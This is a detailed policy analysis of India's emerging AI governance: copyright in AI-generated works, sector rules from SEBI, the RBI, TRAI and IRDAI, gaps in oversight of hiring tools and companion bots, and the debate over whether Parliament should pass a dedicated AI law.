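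Since 1994, section 2(d)(vi) of the Act has defined the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work as "the person who causes the work to be created". For a picture made with an image generator, this is most naturally the user who typed the prompt, because the developer built the tool but did not know that anyone would ask for that picture. If an employee writes the prompt at work, the employer will usually own any copyright. The provision is less clear if a company sets up an agent that publishes a new design every hour, because one person may have chosen the theme, another may have configured the agent, and nobody asked for any particular design.

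To qualify for copyright, a work must be original as well as have an author. In 2008 the Supreme Court held, in a case about edited law reports, that originality requires skill, judgment and at least a little creativity, so labour alone is not enough. This standard is fairly low, but a person has to meet it. The publisher of the reports could not claim copyright in the judges' words or in minor corrections to them, but it could stop rivals from copying some of its editorial additions, such as its paragraph divisions and its notes on where judges agreed or dissented.

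If a wedding-card designer in Jaipur types "red and gold card with a peacock" into an AI tool and sells the first picture that appears, she has contributed very little, and a rival may well be able to copy it without liability. If she generates 80 pictures, chooses six, arranges them into a set of cards and adds her own lettering, she has a good claim to copyright in the lettering and the arrangement, though a rival might still be able to copy one of the peacocks on its own. If she draws the peacock by hand and uses AI only to colour it, she owns the copyright in the drawing as she would in any other.

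A long and detailed prompt is harder to classify. The designer might spend a week refining her instructions and know exactly what she wants, yet the prompt may still be closer to a client's brief than to a drawing, since the system determines where each line goes. The US Copyright Office took roughly this view in 2023, when it refused to register an image that an Indian lawyer, Ankit Sahni, had made with an AI tool called RAGHAV. Sahni had given the tool his own photograph of a sunset, chosen a Van Gogh painting as the style and set how strongly to apply it. The Office refused because the tool, and not Sahni, had determined how to combine the two pictures.

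India's Copyright Office had registered the same picture in 2020 with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors, then gave notice a year later that it intended to withdraw the registration. The refusal of DABUS makes another such registration unlikely.

Section 2(d)(vi) allows a more generous approach than the American one. A lawyer could argue that Parliament must have meant to protect works with no human creativity, because otherwise it would not have needed a special rule on who their author is. Another could argue that the rule only identifies the author and that section 13, which limits protection to "original" works, still applies. The second reading is easier to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2008 decision. It also fits the technology of 1994, when a person using a computer to compose music or draw a chart still made most of the creative choices. But the Act does not define "computer-generated",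 so a court could reject this reading.

AI-generated video and sound recordings may have stronger protection. Under the Act, the author of a film or sound recording is its producer, the person who takes the initiative and responsibility for making it. The Act also does not expressly require films or sound recordings to be original. An AI-generated advertising film might therefore be protected even if a poster from the same campaign is not, a result Parliament probably never intended.

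The DABUS decision does not bind the courts, and copyright in India does not depend on registration. A certificate is useful mainly as evidence of ownership. The Jaipur designer can sue a rival without one, but she should keep her drafts, prompts and edits to show what she contributed. She should also not rely too heavily on an AI company's terms of service. A clause giving users all rights in the output can pass on only the rights that exist, and it does not protect her from a third party's claim if the peacock copies someone else's painting.

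Patents raise a similar issue, because an application has to name an inventor, and most countries where Thaler has named DABUS have refused to accept a machine as the inventor. Someone who uses AI to find a new drug would therefore be wise to record what the human researchers contributed. DPIIT is also responsible for the Patents Act.

### What MeitY can and cannot decide

The DPIIT committee has not published its second working paper, which was due in February 2026 and was supposed to deal with ownership, originality and liability for AI output. Three members said that the committee had not met since June, according to Hindustan Times' *Government panel to study AI-copyright hasn't met since June* (2026). One told the newspaper that "the fizz has gone out from the government's side" and thought that training on copyrighted work had become the status quo, with little public opposition. Public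 comments on the first paper closed on 6 February, and DPIIT has not issued a revised version.

This leaves a gap in MeitY's plan that the ministry cannot fill by itself. In December 2025 Pande expected the government to follow the two papers with a bill to amend the Copyright Act. The main options, and who would have to act on each, are:

| Option | Change needed | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Leave training to the courts | None | The Delhi High Court, then perhaps the Supreme Court |
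| Allow free training, with or without an opt-out | Amend section 52 of the Copyright Act | DPIIT would propose it and Parliament would have to pass it |
| Require a royalty | Add a compulsory licence to the Copyright Act | DPIIT and Parliament |
| Say how much human contribution AI output needs | Amend the Act's rules on authorship and originality | DPIIT and Parliament |
| Make subsidised developers disclose their training sources | New conditions for public funding | MeitY |

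MeitY has some influence over the rest. Its consultation paper could ask for views on copyright, and a scientist from the ministry sits on the DPIIT committee. But DPIIT has no seat on the AIGEG. The DPIIT committee's members have strong and conflicting interests. Besides Nasscom's representatives, they include Ramanujan, who told the court that storage for training was infringement, and Ameet Datta, who appeared in the same case for news publishers and the music industry. DPIIT would probably have to choose a policy without their full agreement.

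To help Indian models work well in languages such as Odia and Santali, the ministry could pay publishers and broadcasters for archives in those languages and let the developers it supports train on them. This would not require an amendment, and it would give at least some developers a lawful source of text if ANI won its appeal. It would not help the many Indian companies that build products on foreign models, because they have no control over what those models were trained on and often cannot find out.

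## Rules made by sector regulators

A MeitY official told Hindustan Times that the framework would set only general principles and leave the detail to sector regulators. Four regulators have already started, but only SEBI, the securities regulator, has binding rules in force. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) have published drafts, and the insurance regulator, IRDAI, has set up a working group.

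| Regulator | Whom it binds | Main requirement | Status | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBI | Investment advisers, and since 2025 everyone SEBI regulates | Sole responsibility for AI output; advisers must also disclose how far they use AI | In force since December 2024 (advisers) and February 2025 (everyone else) | For advisers: inspections, refunds of fees, suspensions and market bans |
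| RBI | Banks, other lenders and credit bureaus | Check, monitor and answer for every model | Draft of 24 June 2026 | No penalties in the draft |
| TRAI | Licensed telecom companies that use AI | Board-approved AI policy, approval before use, reports of serious incidents | Draft of 30 October 2026 | No separate penalties in the draft |
| IRDAI | Nobody yet | None yet | Working group formed on 17 June 2026 | None yet |

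### Investment advice

SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Investment Advisers) Regulations, 2013* make an adviser who uses AI tools to any extent "solely responsible" for the resulting advice and for the security of clients' data. The adviser must also tell clients how much it uses AI. SEBI added both duties in December 2024. They also apply to stockbrokers who give advice as a sideline, even though those brokers do not have to register as advisers.

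Some older duties in the regulations may affect the use of AI more than the disclosure requirement does. Advisers must record a signed and dated rationale for their advice and keep it for at least five years. An adviser who passes on a model's choice of shares without understanding it will find it hard to write that rationale.

A client who loses money can complain to the adviser, who has 21 days to resolve the complaint. If it remains unresolved, the dispute can go to mediation, conciliation, arbitration or an ombudsman. SEBI can also inspect the adviser's records, suspend the adviser and order a refund of fees with interest. If the client paid ₹20,000 for advice and lost ₹3 lakh by following it, a refund would return only the ₹20,000 plus interest. The client would have to seek the rest through arbitration or in court, and would probably have to show that the advice was unsuitable or careless,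 since shares can fall even after good advice.

SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025) extended sole responsibility for AI tools to everyone SEBI regulates, whether they build the tools or buy them. This responsibility covers investors' data, the tools' output and compliance with the law, and took effect on 10 February 2025, according to SCC Online (2025).

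SEBI has also required brokers and others to report their AI systems since 2019, so it has some idea of who uses AI. The National Stock Exchange was still enforcing this requirement in April 2026, with a firm deadline and penalties for lapses, according to Chartered Secretary (2026), a professional journal. SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in November that AI guidelines on disclosure, accountability and human oversight would come soon, according to Mint's *Sebi to issue AI guidelines for capital markets soon* (2026).

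### The Reserve Bank's draft on models

RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* covers much more than AI. Even a spreadsheet counts as a model if a bank uses it to set lending rates. A bank would be accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, including those it buys.

A bank would list all its models, rate their risk and have someone independent of the developers and users check each one before and after deployment. The board's risk committee would approve the high-risk models. AI models would need additional tests for bias and for behaviour under unusual or hostile inputs. They would also need human oversight and a way to switch them off. The bank would have to let customers who deal with an AI system reach a person on request.

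A bank that bought a model from a supplier would have to validate it itself, even if the model came with a certificate, and the contract would have to give both the bank and the RBI audit rights. If the supplier disclosed too little, the bank would have to reduce the risk, for example by limiting how it used the model. That could keep some closed frontier models out of lending decisions, unless their developers agreed to share more with banks than they usually publish.

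Comments on the draft closed on 24 July, according to RBI (2026), and a November overview in Mint mentioned only the draft. Even a final version would be weaker than SEBI's regulations, because nearly every provision uses "should", the stated purpose is to "assist" lenders, and the RBI's binding directions prevail over the guidance in any conflict. But the RBI supervises these lenders, so few would ignore its guidance.

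### Telecoms and insurance

TRAI's draft resembles the RBI's. It would make a company "accountable for the outcome of all AI systems used by it", according to Mint's *Trai proposes mandatory AI policies, incident reporting for telcos*. It would also require an inventory and human oversight. Without waiting for MeitY's paper, three regulators have therefore arrived at the same basic principle that a regulated business is responsible for the AI systems it uses.

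Unlike the RBI, TRAI would require companies to report critical and high-severity AI incidents to it. It has not defined those levels or set a reporting deadline, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos*. If an AI spam filter like Airtel's marked a hospital's appointment reminders as spam for two days, the company would have to log the incident, but it could not tell from the draft whether to report it. Companies would also have to answer users' complaints about AI harm within a "reasonable timeframe", which is vaguer than SEBI's 21 days.

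Comments on the draft closed on 27 November. Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026) notes that the draft has no separate penalty regime. Breaches of other laws would go to the authorities that enforce them.

Of the sector regulators, IRDAI is the furthest from having AI rules. Its working group includes experts from insurers, CERT-In and the Reserve Bank's technology subsidiary, according to TaxGuru's *IRDAI Forms AI Working Group to Strengthen Governance in Insurance Sector* (2026). The group is studying how insurers use AI and how other countries regulate it. It had three months to make recommendations. In *India's insurance regulator steps in to govern AI adoption*, Libatique (2026) expected these to form the basis of the industry's first formal AI framework. Until IRDAI acts on them, insurers have only its general rules and the wider law to follow.

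### A refused loan

Suppose a tailor in Nagpur applies to a bank for a ₹5 lakh loan to buy sewing machines. The bank uses a supplier's AI model to score applicants. The model gives her a low score and the bank turns her down.

If the RBI had already adopted its draft unchanged, the bank would have had to meet most of its duties before she applied. It would probably rate the model as high-risk, because the model affects customers directly and the bank relies on it heavily, so the board's risk committee would have to approve it. The bank's own validators would test whether the model treats particular groups unfairly. They might check whether it underrates self-employed people with irregular incomes. The bank would also need a way for staff to override the score, but the draft would let it have them supervise the model without reviewing each refusal.

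The tailor first needs to know why the bank refused her loan. Under the RBI's existing fair-lending instructions, banks must give applicants the main reasons in writing. "Low credit score" is a reason, but she could not work out from it what to fix. The draft would not help her much, because it would require higher standards of explanation for models that significantly affect customers without giving customers a right to the explanation.

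Her best remedy comes from credit reporting rules, which have nothing to do with AI. Her next step should be to ask for the credit report the bank used, which she can do under the Credit Information Companies (Regulation) Act, 2005. If the report lists a loan she has repaid as unpaid, she can have it corrected, and RBI rules entitle her to ₹100 for each day the correction takes beyond 30 days. She can then apply again, to this bank or another.

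Her position is weaker if the data are right and the model lowers her score because her deposits are irregular. She can complain to the bank, but the draft extends complaint procedures only to "consumer facing models". That term clearly covers a chatbot, but it may not cover a scoring model she never sees. The RBI could close this gap by referring to models that affect consumers.

If the bank rejects her complaint or does not reply within 30 days, she can go to the RBI's ombudsman free of charge. The ombudsman can deal with poor service, such as a failure to give reasons, but the scheme has long excluded complaints about a bank's commercial judgment, which usually includes the decision whether to lend. She can realistically expect at most a fresh review by a loan officer, and perhaps some compensation for the bank's delay. She is unlikely to recover the profit she lost when she had to turn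 down an order for school uniforms, because the bank had no duty to lend to her.

The draft appears to go further in one sentence, which reads that a lender "should not use any model that harms consumer". Taken literally, this would rule out credit scoring, since every scoring model turns away some people who would have repaid. The RBI will have to define harm before customers or its own inspectors can use the sentence.

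The draft would therefore do more to prevent unfair refusals than to put them right. Prevention may well help applicants more overall, because few people complain about a refused loan and one correction to a model can help thousands. But it depends on the RBI checking the banks' tests, because the tailor cannot check them.

### Uses with no strong regulator

Kazim Rizvi, founder of the think tank The Dialogue, told NDTV that regulation by sector leaves start-ups room to experiment and gives people harmed by AI decisions a clear route to redress. SEBI's rules support the claim about redress fairly well and the RBI's draft supports it less, but neither helps people harmed by AI outside a regulated industry.

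A job applicant rejected by an AI hiring tool is in a worse position than a borrower rejected by a bank's AI. The non-binding Governance Guidelines treat recruitment platforms as deployers, just like banks that score credit, according to Mondaq's *Why India's new AI guidelines matter to every business*. But no regulator inspects hiring software the way the RBI can inspect a bank's models. Labour law prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment, but a candidate who never learns that software screened her out is unlikely to invoke it.

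Rules for a regulated profession may not cover general chatbots that do the same work. SEBI's definition of an investment adviser covers only those who advise "for consideration", and it excludes advice given through electronic media that is widely available to the public. A registered adviser who uses a chatbot to choose shares for a client must disclose this and is responsible for the advice. If the client gets the same tip directly from a free chatbot, its developer may owe the client neither duty. SEBI could argue that an answer written for one person is not "widely available", but the exclusion was written when the obvious examples were newspapers and television.

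Companion bots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner, fit even less clearly under any sector regulator. If one encouraged a lonely teenager to stop seeing friends, financial and telecom regulators would have no reason to act, and a health regulator might have one only if the company had marketed the bot as treatment. That leaves MeitY, whose current rules mostly concern illegal content and deepfakes. The lawyer NS Nappinai told NDTV that regulation must extend beyond intermediaries to any person using AI.

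Some consumer rules apply across sectors. From January 2027, amended e-commerce rules will cover algorithmic rankings, misleading search results and sponsored listings, Mint reports. They will help shoppers, but not job applicants or the teenager.

### One model under several regulators

Sector regulators mainly have power over the companies they license, and developers of general-purpose models usually aren't among them. If a bank, an insurer and a phone company all use the same model, each may have to test it at considerable cost, but none of their regulators can order the developer to correct a fault. The RBI's draft asks banks to consider the risks of relying on a few suppliers and of updates that change a model's behaviour. A large bank can demand advance notice of updates in its contract, but a two-person investment advisory firm has to accept the developer's standard terms, even though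 it has the same sole responsibility under SEBI's rules as a large advisory firm.

In a letter to the government, TRAI (2023) argued against regulating AI one sector at a time. It wrote that a framework for telecoms "cannot be treated in isolation" and proposed one for all sectors. It wanted an independent statutory authority and binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people, according to The Hindu BusinessLine's *TRAI recommends regulatory framework by government for AI, big data*. The government has not acted on this proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *Telecom regulatory body wants companies to report serious AI failures*. TRAI's new draft guidelines for telecoms therefore look like a second-best option.

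Sector rules can also overlap. Airtel's corporate group includes a phone company and a payments bank. If both used the same fraud-detection model, the group would have to list it in two inventories and approve it under two procedures. TRAI prescribes three risk levels, while the RBI would let each bank design its own. The requirements duplicate work but do not conflict, because the group could follow the stricter rule each time.

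The RBI's guidance could conflict with the data protection Act over old customer data. The RBI wants AI models to be reproducible, which may mean keeping the customer records that a bank trained them on. Once the Act's main duties take effect in May 2027, it will generally require the bank to erase personal data it no longer needs, unless another law requires the bank to keep them. Non-binding guidance may not count as such a law. The RBI could resolve the conflict by putting the requirement in a binding direction or by accepting records without names.

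TRAI already convenes a joint committee of regulators that could settle such matters. The committee met for the ninth time in October 2025 with representatives of the RBI, SEBI, MeitY and the home and consumer affairs ministries, according to JSA's *Semi Annual Telecommunications Compendium July to December 2025* (2026). It deals with spam and cyber fraud, and has produced results such as a phased move of banks and insurers to phone numbers beginning with 1600. The same members could agree on one incident form and one definition of an AI system, but they could not create powers over developers that none of them has.

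### Uneven expertise

The bodies that officials call sector regulators have very different powers. JSA (2025) lists the RBI, SEBI, IRDAI and the Indian Council of Medical Research among those that keep the lead role under the Governance Guidelines. The first three can license and penalise companies. The research council funds research and publishes ethics guidance, but cannot fine or close a hospital whose AI tool misses tumours.

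Companies in well-supervised industries may also lack the skills that the new rules assume. *Why India wants telecom operators to report critical AI cybersecurity incidents* (Barik, 2026) reports that none of the Indian organisations affected by the AI agent intrusions that CERT-In disclosed had noticed them, and that most of these organisations were in IT services and finance. A duty to report incidents, like the one TRAI proposes, is of little use if companies do not detect them.

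### The comparison with cybersecurity teams

The MeitY official modelled the plan on the sector teams that work alongside CERT-In. The finance team, for example, knows how payment systems work and can warn every bank when one is attacked. CERT-In collects reports from all sectors and can spot an attack that moves from banks to power companies. AI regulators could divide the work of sharing incident reports and test methods in the same way.

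But the comparison leaves out CERT-In's role in sectors that have no team of their own. A recruitment company, for example, still has to report a security breach to CERT-In and follow its directions. AI has no national body with comparable powers, since the planned safety institute would only advise. If MeitY copied the sector teams without also creating an AI counterpart to CERT-In, hiring tools and companion bots would remain outside the system.

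Cybersecurity teams also have a simpler task, because they broadly agree that an intruder should not be in the system, whether it belongs to a bank or a hospital. Regulators of AI have to decide how many creditworthy people a bank may wrongly refuse, or how many tumours a scanning tool may miss, and answering one question does little to help them decide the other. This is a good reason to leave the details to people who know each industry, but it means that general principles will settle fewer cases than they do in cybersecurity.

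The two arrangements also differ in who is in charge. CERT-In belongs to MeitY and coordinates the sector teams, whereas the RBI, SEBI, TRAI and IRDAI have their own Acts and do not report to the ministry. MeitY can publish principles and ask these regulators to follow them. If a regulator declined, or took years to write its rules, the ministry could not write them itself without new powers from Parliament.

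## Whether India needs a dedicated AI law

MeitY would need new powers from Parliament to oversee the uses of AI that no regulator covers. Parliament could grant them through a dedicated AI law or by amending existing Acts. Lawyers, founders, campaigners and MPs were arguing about this well before October 2026, when the IT minister backed legislation.

### The case for a law soon

NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that India has always been cautious about regulating technology, and therefore late. She wants a robust AI law soon. She considers the IT Rules, which govern intermediaries, useful only as a stopgap, because the law has to cover anyone who uses AI. If a landlord uses an AI tool to screen out tenants of a particular religion, for example, the IT Rules do not apply, because the landlord is not an intermediary. She wants the new law to specify which kinds of AI development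 and use are allowed, require watermarks and notices on AI-generated content, strengthen privacy and define AI-related crimes, while leaving room for business.

Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity lawyer, made a similar case when the Governance Guidelines came out, noting that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Murali Krishnan's *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (2025), a report for the broadcaster DW, adds that Duggal would grant AI systems conditional legal personality. That could leave victims uncompensated, since a company might then blame a system that owns nothing. Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs told NDTV that India is two or three years late and that the government should first address existing harms.

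Some of those harms come from the government itself. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because a Telangana state computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. The system dropped thousands of families. Officials trusted it and left the families to prove that they were poor. No law required anyone to explain or check the decision. Pattanaik wants an AI Act that borrows the EU's risk categories and holds the state to the same standard as business.

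Campaigners have the same worry about policing. By 2024 the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, had recorded more than 120 government contracts for facial recognition, according to Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026). During the AI summit in February 2026, Delhi Police ran more than 4,000 AI-enabled cameras that compared passers-by with databases of suspects and repeat protesters. In The Wire, the foundation called for binding duties for high-risk systems. Amnesty International said after the summit that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable regulation, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026).

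The courts will not supply the missing rules for now. In August 2026 the Supreme Court declined to write guidelines for the central and state governments' use of AI, and instead asked the central government to consider the petitioner's request (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*).

### The case for taking time

Kazim Rizvi of The Dialogue thinks India is right not to hurry. Sector regulators can see the risks in their own industries and are already responding, as SEBI did with its rule for investment advisers. They can start from the Governance Guidelines, and their experience will show where the law has gaps. Rizvi told NDTV that the government should then fill those gaps as soon as possible.

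A MeitY official gave Hindustan Times a practical reason for caution, saying that the ministry can be strict in critical sectors such as banking, but "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone".

Others think current law already covers much of what a dedicated AI law would. In *India's AI Governance Regime*, Krishnamurthy (2026) argues that existing law holds whoever deploys an AI system responsible for foreseeable harm, and that the Constitution obliges public bodies to act fairly and treat people equally. On this view, the widow in Hyderabad already had a remedy, because she could challenge the decision in the High Court. But a court challenge is a lot to ask of someone who cannot afford rice, especially when nobody has to tell her what went wrong.

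Several founders fear that a law would slow them down. Paul Emmanuel, who runs a data analytics company, told DW that AI is still in its dial-up era and that this is no time for roadblocks. Yash Shah of the software company Momentum91 said that a Bengaluru start-up that wants to use AI to decide on loans, for example, could do so faster in India than under the EU's mandatory risk rules. That was true in November 2025, but it would be less true if the Reserve Bank adopted its June 2026 draft, in which it asks lenders to check such models before using them.

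Some industry leaders are open to regulation. In October Srikanth Velamakanni, chairman of the software industry body Nasscom, said India should write its own safety accord rather than copy the one American AI companies had just signed at the White House. He also said safety rules should become stricter as systems become more powerful and autonomous. Ganesh Gopalan, who heads the AI company Gnani.ai, wanted foreign and Indian developers to face the same rules because they compete for the same customers, ETV Bharat reported.

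### A short statute with sector rules beneath it

NDTV's analysis of 28 October proposes a middle course with three tiers. A central law would set common principles, such as transparency, risk assessment, human oversight and a ban on unacceptable uses. Sector regulators would write the detailed rules. The third tier is enforcement, because rules without an identifiable regulator and effective remedies would be little more than declarations.

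Under the central law, a hospital that uses AI to read scans would have to assess the risks and keep a doctor involved. A health regulator would decide how accurate the tool must be, order audits and impose penalties. A patient could ask for an explanation and a review. The central law would also state that it operates alongside the data protection Act, the Copyright Act and the IT Act, so that companies do not face conflicting duties.

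The analysis opposes an omnibus Act covering every aspect of AI because it would need so many rules and technical standards that it would add another layer of law instead of simplifying existing law. This is a fair warning, but the three-tier plan needs many of the same rules and only shifts the job of writing them to regulators. The hospital example shows why this is difficult, since India has no national health regulator with the Reserve Bank's powers.

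### What MPs have proposed

Much of the pressure for a law has come from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Its MP Sujeet Kumar said in January 2026 that courts were struggling with AI-related offences because they had no framework or precedents to guide them, according to NewsDrum's *India lacks good regulatory framework for Artificial Intelligence, says Odisha BJP MP*. Kumar also sits on the cross-party parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, chaired by another BJP MP, which asked the government in March to "explore the possibility of a comprehensive legislation" against the misuse of AI. The request is part of one sentence near the end of the committee's report of more than 200 pages, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), and the committee did not outline what the law should contain. At the time the government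 still said existing laws were enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law*.

Individual MPs have been more specific. The Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, 2025 is a private member's bill, meaning one proposed by an MP who is not a minister. Bar and Bench's *Bill in Parliament proposes penalties of upto ₹5 crore* identifies its sponsor as Bharti Pardhi of the BJP, and the Lok Sabha's official record, *The Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, 2025*, shows that the lower house let her introduce it. Mondaq's *Moving Towards Responsible And Ethical Use Of AI* gives the date as 17 December 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill* gives 5 December. The earlier date is more likely because it was a Friday, when the house normally takes up private members' business.

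Pardhi's bill would create an ethics committee appointed by the central government. AI surveillance would need the committee's prior approval, and the committee would have to review systems used in policing, lending and hiring. Developers would have to disclose their data sources, explain decisions that affect individuals, audit their systems for bias and withdraw any system with serious bias until they had fixed it. Fines could reach ₹5 crore, and repeat offenders could face criminal liability.

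The bill would go further than anything the government has described, but its ban on discrimination has large gaps. As Mondaq summarises it, these systems could not discriminate "solely" on the basis of race, religion or gender. The list omits caste, and the word "solely" means a lender could defend its model by arguing that it had also considered income or address.

Baijayant Panda, also of the BJP, has drafted a narrower bill against AI imitations of real people. The house was due to take it up on 7 August 2026 but adjourned repeatedly that day, as Debroy (2026) reported in *Kendrapara MP Baijayant Panda’s Bills Seek Stricter Safeguards For Children*. The bill would give platforms 24 hours to remove a deceptive imitation, or 12 hours if it is sexually explicit. MeitY's February rules already set a two-hour limit for both kinds of complaint, so the bill's main additions are criminal penalties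 and explicit exceptions for news, satire and art.

The opposition has proposed less on this question. In February 2025 the Rajya Sabha's *Private Members' Bills* (2025), a record of the upper house, listed a bill by Mausam Noor, then an opposition MP, to protect employees' rights in relation to AI. Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, has concentrated on jobs and foreign companies' control of Indian data. According to The Telegraph India's *Rahul Gandhi doubles down on Parliament posture*, he claims the trade deal with the United States will make it hard for India to get transparency into these companies' source code and algorithms. If he is right, the deal would also limit what an AI law could demand, though a regulator could still test a system without reading its code.

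None of these bills is likely to become law. Parliament has passed only 14 private members' bills since independence, the last in 1970.

### How far the two sides really differ

The experts' dispute, like the officials', is partly about words. People who say they want a law and people who say they don't both accept new legal provisions:

| Who | Preferred form | New provisions they accept |
|---|---|---|
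| Nappinai | A robust AI law, soon | Duties for anyone who uses AI, and specific crimes |
| Pattanaik | An AI Act with risk categories | The same duties for government and business |
| NDTV's analysis | A short Act of common principles | Powers for sector regulators, and a right to explanation and review |
| Rizvi | Sector rules first, with a standalone law left open | Targeted measures wherever gaps appear |
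| Officials quoted in November | Existing Acts, with no standalone regime at the outset | A liability framework and provisions to fill gaps |

The Governance Guidelines recommend amending the IT Act, although Amal Mohanty, one of their lead authors, told DW that India favours self-regulation and voluntary measures.

A standalone AI Act would not necessarily require more than an amendment to the IT Act. Parliament could add a long AI chapter to the IT Act with everything Nappinai wants, or pass a five-page standalone Act that required very little. Officials have used the terms loosely. In July, Pattanaik notes, the MeitY secretary said it was probably time to look at "a separate legislation". The officials quoted in November wanted to avoid a standalone regime at first. Vaishnaw wants a law, but Hindustan Times reported that he also says the European approach is to "swat" every innovation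 early. The remaining disagreements are about what the law would do.

### Gaps that amendments might leave

Parliament can in principle close any gap by amending an existing Act, but this would require action from several ministries, each with its own priorities. The consumer affairs ministry handles product liability, DPIIT handles copyright and the labour ministry handles hiring. If the labour ministry did not act, even a well-drafted amendment to the IT Act would not help a job applicant rejected by software.

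A dedicated AI law could change all these Acts at once. The data protection Act did this in 2023, when it amended the IT Act, the telecom regulator's Act and the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request government records. The change to the Right to Information Act removed a specific test for weighing personal privacy against the public interest. Dey and Gupta (2026) argue in *AI summit's lofty slogan contrasts with shrinking right to information* that the data protection Act has fundamentally undermined the right to information, which people like the widow need to find out how officials reached a decision. Any amendments to other Acts in an AI bill will therefore deserve as much attention as its main clauses.

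Government use of AI is the gap the current plan is least likely to close. The Reserve Bank can inspect a bank's model, but no independent regulator checks police use of facial recognition, and the data protection Act lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. Vaishnaw's answer so far is to approve which companies may bid for government AI projects, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*. That may keep out poor suppliers, but it would not help someone wrongly removed from a list by an approved supplier's system.

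She would benefit a good deal from a modest rule that made officials give written reasons, and have a person check the records, before stopping anyone's rations. In her case, the check might have taken an hour. Parliament could put the rule in any Act, but a general AI law is the most natural place for it because the IT Act's rules mostly concern online services.

### How long a law would take

India's data protection law is the best available measure of speed, because MeitY was responsible for that too. An expert committee published the first draft bill in July 2018. The government introduced its own version in 2019, withdrew it in 2022 after a parliamentary committee had asked for dozens of changes, and started again. Parliament passed the new bill in August 2023, and the rules needed to run it followed only in November 2025. Other jurisdictions have been faster with AI:

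| Law | First full draft | Passed | Main duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's data protection Act | July 2018 | August 2023 | May 2027 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | First set for August 2026, then postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Mid-2024 | December 2024 | January 2026 |
| Japan's AI promotion Act | February 2025 | May 2025 | September 2025 |

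The Indian law will have taken almost nine years to go from first draft to full effect. The delays came from ministries, which had to settle the policy, redraft the bill and write the rules. Parliament passed the final bill within a week of its introduction. Quick passage is common. More than half of the bills introduced since the 2024 election have passed both houses in the same session, according to The New Indian Express' *Parliament sees growing trend of bills introduced and passed in same session* (2026).

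An amendment might not be faster. Since 2023, the government has been preparing a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act, and Chambers and Partners still described it as a draft in 2026. The home ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the new Act would also deal with AI, so the government may have to choose between finishing it and starting afresh.

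Making rules under an existing Act is much quicker than passing a new one. MeitY published its draft on synthetic content in October 2025, and binding rules were in force four months later. But the Internet Freedom Foundation complained that the final version added sweeping prohibitions that were not in the draft, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users*. The foundation counted only three or four civil society groups at MeitY's April meeting on its next amendment, The Federal's *Activists slam MeitY’s IT Rules consultation with ‘spare’ civil society participation* reported.

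Pattanaik argues that rules made by one ministry, without a vote in Parliament, are as easy to reverse as to issue. An Act would be harder to undo, but a vote does not guarantee scrutiny. The New Indian Express reports that up to nine recent bills passed without any MP speaking except the minister in charge. If the government wants MPs to examine an AI bill properly, it can send the bill to a committee, which would delay it by some months.

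### Whether a statute would age too fast

NDTV's analysis argues that technology moves faster than legislation, so a law that tries to define every model and capability will soon be obsolete. The EU's experience supports this. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. The technical standards then fell behind schedule, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems.

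If India copied the EU's design, the second problem would be worse there, because India has less experience writing AI standards and fewer bodies able to certify products. It could reduce the risk by bringing each duty into force only once the relevant standard is ready.

The 26-year-old IT Act's offences have lasted better than its categories of companies. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the Act is technology-neutral, and this is largely true of the offences. Stealing someone's identity with a cloned voice, for example, is still identity theft. But courts still cannot say whether a chatbot company is an intermediary. An AI law would therefore probably last longer if it described what people must not do and left the definitions of terms such as "frontier model" to rules that a ministry can update. South Korea did this with its computing threshold for the most powerful models,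 which it set in a decree rather than in its AI law.

Broad wording is open to legal challenge, however. A court struck down MeitY's fact-check rule partly because its wording was vague, and courts could make the same objection to a duty to make AI "human-centric", a principle that Vaishnaw calls settled. Principles work best as instructions to regulators. Rules that carry a fine or a prison sentence have to be more exact, even if Parliament must then revise them more often.

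### The cost to small firms

The maximum fine matters less to a small company than the work of complying, but it affects whether investors and founders will take a risk. Pardhi's ₹5 crore maximum would be two and a half years' revenue for a start-up that earns ₹2 crore a year, and almost nothing for Google. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000, which a start-up could survive and a large developer would hardly notice.

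The EU handles this better. It generally caps fines for breaching its high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Under that formula, the Indian start-up would pay at most ₹6 lakh. India could adopt the formula without the rest of the EU's Act.

South Korea's law covers uses such as hiring and lending, and requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. The government promised at least a year without fines so that companies could adjust. As a result, it was still unclear in December 2026 whether the law's penalties work or how many small firms they would hurt. Indian founders will get better evidence from Korea in 2027 and 2028.

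A law could also save small firms money. A start-up that sells to several industries would benefit more from common definitions and a single test report that every sector regulator accepted than from an exemption. The start-up could also win over a cautious hospital or bank more easily if both sides knew who would be liable for a mistake.

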